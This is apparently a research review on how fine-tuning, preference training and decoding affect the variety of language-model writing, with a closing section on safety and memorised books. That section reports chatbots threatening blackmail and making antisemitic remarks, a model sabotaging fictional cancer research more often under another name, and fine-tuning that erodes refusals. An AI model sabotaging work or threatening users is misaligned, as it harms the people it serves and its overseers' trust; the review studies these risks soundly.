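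Other studies of survey-style answers found similar results. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated 929 participants in a study of beliefs about security. The original model produced only 19 different sets of beliefs, compared with 340 among people, and fine-tuning on a small human sample made its answers much more varied. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on opinion surveys. On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, nearly as low as on the training questions.

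Jo also found that training a model on varied answers of one kind can damage its writing of another kind. After training on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the model cut off about a third of its stories early, and more of its stories were about a girl in a village. Its jokes had more varied set-ups but usually stopped before the punchline. These observations come from Jo's reading of 100 responses per prompt from one very small model, but they give developers a reason to check how a new style affects other kinds of writing.

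### Familiar and unfamiliar metaphors

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) are more pessimistic about varied fine-tuning data. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, they argue that models learn their most common answers in pretraining and that supervised fine-tuning only brings them out.

They first compared checkpoints of two Olmo 3 and two Tülu 3 models, using 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average embedding similarity between answers was already 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT, and 0.81 to 0.84 at the end of post-training. They conclude that most of the convergence comes before preference optimisation. This is fairly convincing for the Olmo models, which had reached 0.79 and 0.81 after SFT. It is less convincing for the Tülu models, which rose from 0.71 and 0.73 after SFT to 0.80 and 0.82 after DPO. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed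 different ideas, so the Tülu answers may still have been varied after SFT.

The more informative experiments tested whether training examples could change a model's choice of metaphor. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors. The metaphors were there to teach the format "X is a Y" and did not include the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still used some metaphors for these topics more often than others, such as a river for time.

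They then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. In one version, the new metaphor used the model's existing favourite. In another, it used food: for example, time became a sandwich and nostalgia a cupcake. The table shows how often the favourite appeared in 100 answers when they trained all the model's parameters.

| Topic and favourite | No example of the topic | One example with the favourite | One example with food |
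|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Adding one example of an image the model already used often made that image much more common for every topic except nostalgia. The model never used any of the food metaphors, even though the test prompt was identical to the training prompt and it had trained on each example about 14 times. In a version of the experiment that trained only a small set of added parameters, the model's sixth most common image reached only 1–12% after the same treatment. For the topic of time, the model learned the sandwich metaphor only when the training set contained five to seven copies.

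Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify an existing preference but not easily introduce a new one, so more varied instruction data may not solve the problem. More encouragingly, every favourite image in their table became less common after training on a food metaphor, although the model didn't copy the food. The falls of four percentage points could easily be chance, but the fall from 79% to 32% for nostalgia is too large to be a sampling error. Training on unusual examples may therefore weaken a stock image, even if the model doesn't adopt the new one. Each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment needs repeating.

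Fortier and colleagues also made base models' answers converge without further training. When a prompt began "Sure! Happy to help" before asking for a metaphor about time, Llama's base model compared time to a river 87% of the time. Olmo's and Qwen's base models compared it to a thief 85% and 76% of the time, respectively. Plainer prompts produced more varied metaphors.

Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. After three well-known metaphors, Llama's base model compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. After three coherent but less conventional ones, it did so in only 29%, and the rest used 26 other images. The base model had learned both stock and unusual metaphors, and the context determined which it produced. A list of clichés is likely to continue with another cliché. Recent base models have also trained on a lot of assistant-like text, so the phrase "Happy to help"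 may itself lead them to write like an assistant.

The experiments cover five topics and one fine-tuned model, and they concern images, which are closer to content than to style. A single odd example among 980 also adds very little variety. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changing the fine-tuning data as a whole, as training on many styles would.

### Why some variety is easier to learn

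SFT can move a model towards its training data but take much longer when the original model was unlikely to produce that data. This could explain why Skobelev and colleagues' models learned the human range of answers while Fortier and colleagues' model ignored the sandwich.

A rare token needs more training steps than a common one to become likely. A step of size η on an observed token raises that token's score by η(1 − q), where q is the token's current probability. For any rare token this is close to η, so each step multiplies the token's odds by about the same factor, however rare it is. If each step doubles the odds, a token that starts at 10% reaches even odds after about three steps, while one that starts at one in 100,000 needs about 17. For most of those 17 steps, the token is still too rare for anyone to notice a change.

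The survey experiments were an easy case because the models trained on thousands of examples and every possible answer appeared in the prompt, so few answers should have started with a tiny probability. A comparison of time to a sandwich starts with almost no probability. A single example couldn't raise it enough, but the model learned the comparison from five to seven copies.

The same account fits Springer and colleagues' finding that more fine-tuning data can make stories less varied, since a model moves closer to its examples even when their range is narrow. If the examples are more varied than the current assistant's writing, the output should become more varied. The account also fits the partial recovery of variety that Karouzos and colleagues saw when Olmo 3 trained on responses from more sources.

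Common registers should be easier to learn than food metaphors for time, because base models already imitate them well once they have some text to continue. Fine-tuning may therefore mainly need to change how responses begin. The success of fine-tuning on single authors' books also suggests that a few million tokens are enough to teach a style. Styles that are rare on the web, or rare for a given kind of request, would need more examples. A recipe written like a sermon, for instance, may be harder to learn than a contract written in the usual legal language.

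### Varied wording and benchmark scores

Developers may also want varied fine-tuning data because it can make a model more capable. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, built training sets of 10,000 to 30,000 examples from a pool of 117,000. They varied the range of topics, finer-grained tags, and tokens. For tokens, they counted only those of medium frequency, because very common ones carry little meaning and very rare ones are often names or typing errors. They controlled each kind of variety separately for the instructions and the responses, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set.

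A language model compared the resulting models' answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, which would score 50 against itself. The table shows the estimated change in score from the least to the most varied training set of each size.

| Examples | Varied tokens in responses | Varied tokens in instructions | Varied topics in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +5.4 | −5.5 | +2.4 |
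| 20,000 | +6.7 | −2.8 | +1.7 |
| 30,000 | +10.1 | −1.8 | +1.5 |

Varied wording in the responses improved answers most, probably because SFT trains directly on the response. Training sets with more varied wording also tended to have longer responses, which judges often prefer, but the improvement remained when Li and colleagues kept the responses at about 500 tokens.

The study didn't measure whether the models' own writing became more varied. Its training data also varied very little in style, because one Llama model had rewritten all the responses to keep their quality even. A training set can have a wide vocabulary and still use the same lists, openings and sentence patterns throughout.

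*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) likewise scores models by how well they predict test examples, not by how varied their writing is. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) does measure variety, in models that describe how a person is speaking. Training on several tasks instead of one reduced the overlap between descriptions from 0.315 to 0.206, but two other measures of lexical diversity fell slightly.

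### The closest test on real prose

A literature search found no study that directly tests whether fine-tuning on a mixture of registers or rhetorical styles makes a model's prose more varied. Such a test would compare copies of one model fine-tuned on equal amounts of text in either one style, many unlabelled styles or many labelled styles. Each copy would answer the same prompts many times, with and without a requested style.

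The closest study to this question is *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,021 comments that 61 experienced American teachers wrote on student essays. The researchers fine-tuned two small assistants on the comments from nine writing assignments and tested them on nine others. The comments come from many writers but are all in one register.

The table shows the average similarity between comments after Tan and colleagues masked quotations from the essays and any replacement text the comments suggested. Without this masking, differences between the students' essays would make the comments look more varied than they are.

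| Source of comments | Overlap in phrases | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.318 | 0.257 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before SFT | 0.591 | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | 0.553 | 0.392 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before SFT | 0.652 | 0.390 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after SFT | 0.438 | 0.278 |

Qwen recovered most of the missing variety, especially in meaning, while Llama improved only slightly. After SFT, only about 75% of each model's comments were accurate and relevant. Tan and colleagues excluded the rest from the comparison, so inaccurate or irrelevant comments don't explain the gain in variety.

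The fine-tuned models also developed new formulas. They put questions in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% in the teachers' comments they had trained on, and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did. They often asked "Why is this relevant?", which suits some essays but is unhelpful in many others. The models seem to have learned that teachers ask questions, but not when a question is useful, and a short stock question is the easiest kind to reproduce.

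Direct preference optimisation didn't solve the problem either. Tan and colleagues trained separate copies of the models to prefer a teacher's comment to a model's. The models learned to tell the two apart almost immediately because their styles differed so obviously, and the range of advice the models gave stayed much the same. Llama's overlap in phrases rose to 0.784.

The weak results may be partly due to too little data. Half of the assignments would supply only about 1,500 comments, while Skobelev and colleagues' models needed about 3,000 examples to match people on the much simpler task of choosing a survey answer. More comments might help, but the teachers' own habits would limit the gain. Nearly half of their comments asked for mechanical corrections, such as fixing spelling, so a model that imitated them perfectly would ask for these just as often.

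## Can a different training objective keep variety without losing quality?

A model can vary its writing more while losing little quality if the alternatives are nearly as good. Suppose a model can open a story in four ways, and a reward model scores one of them 0.90 and the other three 0.88. Always using the best opening gives an average score of 0.90, while using all four equally often gives 0.885. If the other three scored 0.50, the even mixture would average only 0.60. With a weak KL penalty, standard preference training makes the model use the top-scoring opening almost every time, whether the others score 0.88 or 0.50. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the loss in SFT, the choice of preference pairs, or the reward.

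### Gentler fine-tuning

Standard SFT raises the score of the token in the training example and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. An example that says "I like coffee" therefore makes "tea" less likely, even though "tea" would also have been a good word. Unless other examples contain "tea", training continues to shift probability to "coffee" until it has all of it.

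Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, propose a gentler loss called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation). At each step it computes a sharpened copy q of the model's distribution p:

q ∝ p^(1/β)

It then uses q instead of p to decide how far to lower each token's score. The table shows one update with β at 0.7, the value they used, and a step size of 1.

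| Token | Probability | Standard SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| B | 30% | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| C (in the example) | 20% | +0.80 | +0.83 |
| D | 10% | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Compared with standard SFT, GEM lowers the score of the model's current most likely token more and that of the rare token less. Its updates also shrink sooner as C becomes more likely. When C has 90% of the probability and a single rival token has the rest, GEM raises C's score by only 0.04, compared with 0.10 under standard SFT.

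The model that minimizes the GEM loss is more varied than its training data. If the training examples split 90:10 between two phrasings, that model splits 82:18. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proves that GEM is equivalent to applying the standard loss to a sharpened version of the model's distribution. A fully trained GEM model would therefore match an ordinary one sampled at a temperature of about 1.4. Real fine-tuning stops well before that point, so the two differ in practice.

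Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses written by GPT-4 and other assistants, and compared standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with a different training objective called GEM. GEM raised the entropy of the model's output from 0.42 to 0.76. The quality of single answers hardly changed. GEM scored 24.9 in chat and 32.6 in programming, while SFT scored 24.5 and 32.7. The extra variety helped when the model could try repeatedly. Given 100 attempts, the model trained with GEM solved 82.5% of the programming problems at least once, compared with 75.5% for SFT.

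Klypa and Cherednichenko blame the loss of variety in SFT on two things: the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning examples, and it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. GEM mainly addresses the forgetting. To address the neglect, they borrow focal loss from computer vision, where researchers use it to help models learn rare categories. It multiplies each update by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

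where p is the current probability of the token in the example. If γ is 2, a token that the model already predicts with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.03, compared with 1.22 at 10% and 1.07 at 1%. The model therefore learns mostly from tokens it doesn't yet predict well, but without giving the most weight to nearly impossible ones, which may be mistakes in the data.

Klypa and Cherednichenko combined GEM and focal weighting in a loss they call TOFU (tempered focal loss). They tested it on six models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Overlap is Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower means more varied wording. A language model scored quality out of 5.

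| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short prompts | Quality, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Standard SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss alone | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

TOFU's stories overlapped about as little as the base model's and were much better. λ-PR, an earlier loss meant to balance quality and variety, produced by far the least overlap but also the worst text, so overlap means little without a quality score. The quality score covered coherence, consistency and fluency, so a dull story could still score highly.

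TOFU reduced quality more in mathematics. Klypa and Cherednichenko report that it let models solve more problems at least once, while the average success rate stayed level or fell slightly. This is true of most of their tests, but one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse on school mathematics problems. The share it solved at least once rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but its average success rate, the chance that a single answer is correct, fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. It is also unknown how much of TOFU's variety would remain after later preference optimisation.

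### Choosing a rare but good response

Preference optimisation may be the more important stage to change. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that DPO removed more variety from the stories of two older OLMo models than SFT did. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's loss but change which responses go into each pair. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

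1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses whose scores fall within a set percentage of the top of the range become candidates for the chosen response. Those within the same percentage of the bottom become candidates for the rejected one.
3. The method chooses the most unusual of the high-scoring candidates and rejects the most common of the low-scoring ones.
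4. Ordinary DPO training then uses this pair.

"Unusual" can mean that the model gives the response a low probability, that its words are rare among the other responses, or that a language model judges it to be different. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 30%.

| Story | Reward | Share of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper finds a letter | 0.90 | 40% |
| A clockmaker mends a magic watch | 0.85 | 20% |
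| A tax inspector audits a circus | 0.80 | 2% |
| A baker opens a shop, with a muddled plot | 0.50 | 10% |
| A lighthouse keeper story that breaks off | 0.20 | 15% |
| A list of unconnected words | 0.10 | 1% |

The scores span 0.80, and 30% of that is 0.24, so stories above 0.66 can be chosen and stories below 0.34 can be rejected. Standard DPO would pair the lighthouse letter, which has the highest score, with the list of words, which has the lowest. DivPO instead chooses the circus story and rejects the unfinished lighthouse story. At the start of training, the loss on this pair is −log σ(0), or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the circus story and halving that of the unfinished one lowers the loss to 0.63.

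This choice gives up 0.10 of reward in the chosen story. It may also reduce the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response mostly raises the probability of the model's most likely response. The unfinished story is common enough that its probability can be lowered, while the list of words has almost no probability to begin with.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO by asking for 10,000 random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and on average 24% of its attribute values were distinct. With versions of both methods that generated new pairs throughout training, that share fell to 9% after DPO and rose to 54% after DivPO. The reward model's scores barely changed. The abstract reports a 45.6% gain over DPO, which is a difference in percentage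 points. The DivPO figure is more than six times the DPO figure.

In a second test, the models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, but their reward was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model turn the keywords into one-paragraph stories. The stories written from DivPO's keywords contained 15% more distinct words than those written from DPO's. Because the same unmodified model wrote all the stories, this result is evidence about the choice of subject and doesn't test whether DivPO changes a model's style.

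### Giving unusual stories more weight

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the preference pairs but gives more weight to those whose chosen response differs more from the other responses to the same prompt. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the chosen response's deviation, which is its average distance from those other responses. The method needs at least three responses per prompt, because with only two, both have the same deviation.

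This study is especially relevant to varied writing because Chung and colleagues trained on stories that people had posted on Reddit in answer to shared prompts, using readers' upvotes as a measure of quality. DivPO trains on the model's own stories, so it can only promote variety the model already has. Chung and colleagues report that their best model, with 8 billion parameters, was about as varied as the human stories and about as good as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Both semantic and stylistic diversity increased. Quality fell when a prompt had too few training stories, but either a small change to the loss or better stories corrected this.

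A later test of the weighted loss went much worse. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on their own selection of Reddit stories. They compared it with their own method, DivLM, and with DQO, from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). DQO trains for both quality and semantic diversity, and measures diversity with determinantal point processes, which give a set of responses a higher score the less alike they are. For two responses with similarity s, the score is 1 − s², which is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5.

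Each model wrote ten stories for each of 100 prompts. The automatic scores run from 0 to 1, and people rated a smaller sample from 1 to 5.

| Model | Quality | Variety of genre, tone, style and names | Embedding distance | Human rating, quality | Human rating, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.125 | – | – |
| Weighted DPO | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.236 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
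| DQO | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.135 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.226 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Only 1.7% of the stories from weighted DPO were complete, and about 60% contained comments that weren't part of the story. These may come from the training data, since Reddit writers often add notes to their posts. When Peeperkorn and colleagues used the same collection, they removed responses that opened with remarks such as "Feedback welcome." The poor result doesn't refute the original one, because the data and settings differed, but developers evidently can't rely on the method without careful preparation. DQO, by contrast, kept quality high but added almost no variety.

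### Rewarding a whole set of stories

Variety is a property of a set of responses, so some researchers use reinforcement learning to reward each response according to the others in its group. One such method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, 2025), optimises quality and diversity together but measures diversity the same way for every task, as Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. In preliminary experiments, they replaced that measure with language-model judges that assessed variety according to what should vary in each kind of task. This increased meaningful variety further and allowed training to discourage variety where a consistent answer was better.

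DivLM rewards variety in genre, tone, style and names. The model writes ten stories for a prompt, and a language model labels each with one of nine genres, three tones and three styles. A story gets a higher reward if its labels are not overrepresented in the group and if its names differ from those in the other stories. It gets this bonus only if it passes at least two of three checks: following the prompt, finishing the story and leaving out comments.

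Before this stage, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the base model on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. They then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding back part of the difference between the original assistant's weights and the base model's:

θ = θ_fiction + 0.6 × (θ_assistant − θ_base)

The fiction stage alone raised the variety score from 0.38 to 0.57, while reinforcement learning alone raised it only to 0.45. This is some evidence for training on varied writing, but part of the gain probably comes from weaker instruction tuning. The fiction model got back only 60% of its instruction tuning, and variety fell as that share increased. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the novels. The fiction stage also cut the share of complete stories from 73% to 11%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 98.5%.

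DivLM still has the best balance of variety and quality among the models in the table. The average embedding distance between its stories was 76% of the distance between human stories for the same prompts, compared with 42% for the original assistant. The human ratings are more convincing evidence than the automatic variety scores, because the reward encouraged the same features that those scores measure.

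However, DivLM's three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy) are very broad, so a model could switch among them while using the same stock phrases in each. The results also depend heavily on what the reward measures. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded embedding distance instead, the stories ended up about as far apart as DivLM's, but they scored 0.24 for variety in style, lower than the original assistant's 0.29.

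### Do emotional arcs and openings still collapse?

A 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference, raises an objection based on the same weakness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* argues that researchers have judged diversity-preserving methods by superficial measures, such as word overlap and embedding distance. It examines two deeper patterns in creative writing, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening, and reports that variety in both collapses even when training uses these methods. It tentatively attributes the collapse to implicit signals in the preference data, which training exploits and amplifies.

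DivPO's selection rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward model scores hopeful endings slightly higher. Most stories above the quality threshold will then end hopefully, and from these DivPO will pick the one with the most unusual wording or subject. The trained model might write about tax inspectors, beekeepers and deep-sea divers, but end every story with the main character making peace with their father.

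DivLM offers a partial answer, because it shows that a model can learn to vary a feature if the reward measures that feature directly. It doesn't reward different emotional arcs or openings, though tone is related to emotion. A developer could add labels for both, but adding labels one at a time seems unlikely to cover everything that makes prose formulaic.

### The limits of temperature

Raising the temperature takes much less compute than retraining, so any new objective should do better than that. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising it didn't fix the repetitive personas, because quality fell sharply.

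The clearest figures on this trade-off come from a blog post by a developer, Rosmine (2026), *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*. Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 assistants on 185,000 web documents, mostly blog-style and news-style writing. The table shows how often their output had three sentences in a row starting with the same word or contained stray non-English characters, with each measured separately.

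| Text | Repeated sentence openings | Stray characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1.0% |
| SFT, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| SFT, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | 18.6% | 8.1% |

At a temperature of 1, the SFT model repeated sentence openings about as often as people do, as expected from next-token training. But more than a third of its texts contained stray characters. Lowering the temperature removed most of these errors but made the writing repetitive. So training on varied human text alone didn't give this model both variety and clean prose at any of these temperatures.

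Rosmine's Distribution Fine Tuning aims to match the distribution of a whole set of outputs to the training data instead of fitting one example at a time. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers to different prompts had an overlap of 0.063, close to the human figure of 0.061 and below the SFT model's 0.079. The AI detector Pangram also rated a sample of 100 outputs as entirely human. Few of the other studies measured similarity between answers to different prompts.

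These are one developer's own results and need independent confirmation, but other researchers can't reproduce the experiment because Rosmine offers the algorithm as a training service and hasn't disclosed it. Three-quarters of the prompts included an outline of the original human text, which would have supplied much of the content. Stray characters were still about 80 times as common as in human writing. A language-model judge preferred the new model's text to the human original in 40% or about 37% of comparisons, depending on which of the post's figures is used, compared with at most 25% for SFT. The same judge preferred Claude 4.6's text to the human original 94% of the time, so its preferences are a poor guide to whether writing seems human.

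Peeperkorn and colleagues take another approach that requires no training. Their conformative decoding mixes the assistant's predictions with those of its own base model:

log p(token) = γ log p_assistant(token) + (1 − γ) log p_base(token) + constant

They set γ to 0.5, so if the assistant's odds between two words are 90:10 and the base model's are 50:50, the mixture's are 75:25. To keep out nonsense, the method considers only the tokens that top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 would allow from the assistant. This also limits what the method can recover, because if the assistant gives one word a probability of 97%, every alternative is excluded before mixing.

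Stories from four of the five models became more varied, and they resembled human stories at least as closely as before. The gains were modest, and Llama 3.1 8B showed none when Peeperkorn and colleagues compared stories written for the same prompt. Running two models at once also takes much more computing power, which would be a serious drawback for a large commercial assistant.

### When does less variety mean fewer mistakes?

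A measure of raw variety counts a broken story the same as a good one. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) counts variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard. This can change which model looks best. In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's test, weighted DPO had the greatest embedding distance, but only about 17 of its 1,000 stories were finished, compared with 985 of DivLM's.

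The result of such a count can depend on how many outputs the researcher samples. Suppose an assistant always writes acceptable stories but knows only four plots, while a base model never repeats a plot but writes an acceptable story one time in five. In ten attempts, the assistant can supply up to four good plots and the base model about two. In 100 attempts, the assistant still has at most four and the base model has about 20. The assistant is more useful for getting a few ideas quickly, but someone willing to sort through many bad ones would get more from the base model.

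How much of the lost variety came from errors also depends on the task. In Olmo 3, errors accounted for most of the loss in programming but little of it under explicit writing constraints. Karouzos and colleagues found that quality and variety conflicted most in creative writing, but this may not hold for other training recipes. Springer and colleagues developed annotation-anchored training, which kept most of the variety of content with almost no drop in standard benchmark scores.

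For some requests, answers should not vary at all. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types by what a user would want to differ between answers.

| Type of request | What should vary |
|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | Nothing |
| Question with several correct answers | Which correct answer the model gives |
| Random choice, such as a dice roll | The option |
| Problem with one solution | The method |
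| Open-ended design problem | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Plot, tone, genre and other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | The viewpoint |

In their tests, models using higher temperatures or general instructions to be diverse gave an average of about two different answers to questions with one correct answer, so at least one had to be wrong. Their alternative, like verbalized sampling, works through the prompt. The model first identifies the type of request and then receives an instruction about what to vary. With this method, the three commercial models they tested, including GPT-4o, kept to one answer where only one was correct and gave more varied responses to open-ended requests.

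Jain and colleagues also argue that poor measurement exaggerates the trade-off between quality and variety. When they measured GPT-4o's variety by vocabulary and its quality with a reward model, quality fell sharply as variety rose. When they used judges that accounted for the type of task and graded quality against a checklist for each prompt, the trade-off nearly disappeared. The argument is reasonable, but they changed both measures at once, and a five-point checklist could miss a small decline in the prose. The trade-off was also more noticeable in the smaller open-weight models, which identified the type of request correctly only about half the time.

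The task-specific judges also have less of an advantage over embeddings in creative writing. Across all the tasks, the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with human judgements of whether two answers differed, compared with 0.78 for embeddings. For creative writing alone, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.87 for the judges and 0.79 for embeddings. People agreed with one another least often on creative writing.

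The apparent loss of quality from greater variety also depends on the judge. Reward models may give familiar text higher scores, and lay and expert readers can disagree about which of two passages is better. A small fall in a reward model's score, such as DivPO's 6.4%, could therefore reflect worse writing or just less conventional writing. Blind ratings by experienced readers would help distinguish the two, particularly if they read enough outputs from each model to notice repeated phrases.

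## How does more varied writing affect safety?

Developers want models to be consistent in some ways. An assistant should refuse a dangerous request every time, and its values shouldn't depend on whether a user wants a poem or help with a tax form. Occasional lapses matter because people can ask again. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.99%, the chance is about 1%.

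Anthropic also deliberately aims for a stable character, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour it intends its model to have. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) gives two examples of chatbots whose character changed unexpectedly. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called "Sydney", declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. More recently, xAI's Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Neither chatbot sounded like a standard assistant at those moments, so the change would have counted as progress on a measure of variety alone.

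### Varied wording and varied decisions

Variety in how a model writes is different from variety in what it is willing to do. Let d be the model's decision to help or refuse. If every response y makes that decision clear, the entropy of the responses to a prompt x splits into two parts:

H(y | x) = H(d | x) + H(y | d, x)

The entropy of a model's responses is the sum of the variety in its decision and the variety among responses that share a decision. A safer model can therefore be much more varied than a less safe one. Suppose one model always refuses a dangerous request but uses 20 equally likely wordings. Its entropy is 0 + log 20, or about 3.0. Another model has one fixed refusal and one fixed harmful answer, and gives each half the time. Its entropy is log 2 + 0, or about 0.7.

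Varied prose and consistent refusals are compatible in principle. But the same parameters produce both, so training that changes one can disturb the other. Most experiments on variety don't check for this. The results for DivPO and TOFU, for example, cover personas, stories and problem-solving, but not whether the models still refuse when they should.

Methods that bring back part of the base model need particular care, because a base model has had no safety training. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos restored only 60% of their fiction model's instruction tuning, and Peeperkorn and colleagues' decoding method mixes the base model's predictions into every token. Either method could make refusals less reliable as well as stories more varied.

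Making a model safer can also make its writing less varied. If Hamilton and Mimno are right that models write about lighthouse keepers because they have learned to avoid riskier material, then restricting content has narrowed harmless fiction too. Lake and colleagues found that a chat model gave both sides of controversial questions more consistently than its base model did. Many developers would call that an improvement, although it lowers the variety score.

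One result suggests that a change of voice can affect behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The researchers think the model partly detached from the character that its safety training had shaped.

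Training on many registers could have a similar effect if the model treats a new register as a new speaker. The risk is probably small for recipes and contracts, which have little personality. It may be larger for first-person fiction and role-play, which present characters whose values differ from the assistant's.

### Can harmless training data weaken safety?

According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless datasets could weaken it. The second finding matters more here, since a collection of sermons, news reports and forum posts would also be harmless.

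The training objective helps explain the result. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model only for predicting the new examples. If none of them contains a refusal, the loss does not penalise the model for becoming less likely to refuse.

Liu and colleagues also cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write insecure code and found that they then behaved badly in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training examples were harmful, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of training on harmless text in many styles.

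None of this work shows that variety itself makes a model less safe. Fine-tuning on a single style could weaken refusals in the same way, and a varied dataset can include refusals written in many styles. But safe training text doesn't guarantee that the model will remain safe, so developers should repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

### Memorised books

Fine-tuning on good prose carries another risk, because models memorise parts of the books they see in pretraining. Liu and colleagues used almost the same training as the single-author experiment, which two of them also worked on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries of book excerpts into the original text.

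They tested the models with summaries of excerpts from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt. Their main measure is the percentage of a book's words that appear in any of those outputs as part of a matching run of at least five words. They excluded phrases that were already in the prompt.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of the average book by this measure, and its longest copied run was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5% of books by other authors. The longest copied run in the study was more than 460 words. GPT-4o reproduced 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the book.

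*Coraline* is an extreme case. Across all the books by other authors, about 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Those long runs make up roughly 3% of the books' text.

The percentages also combine 100 attempts at every excerpt. A run that appears in only 2% of outputs has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. The study therefore measures how much text someone could extract through repeated requests, which is what matters for a copyright claim. A single request would usually return much less.

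The models seem to have learned these passages in pretraining. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found that the base model reproduced a lot of the books, while the instruction-tuned model reproduced very little. Post-training had suppressed the memorised text without removing it, since fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on Murakami restored most of the copying. This included copying from two French novels, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

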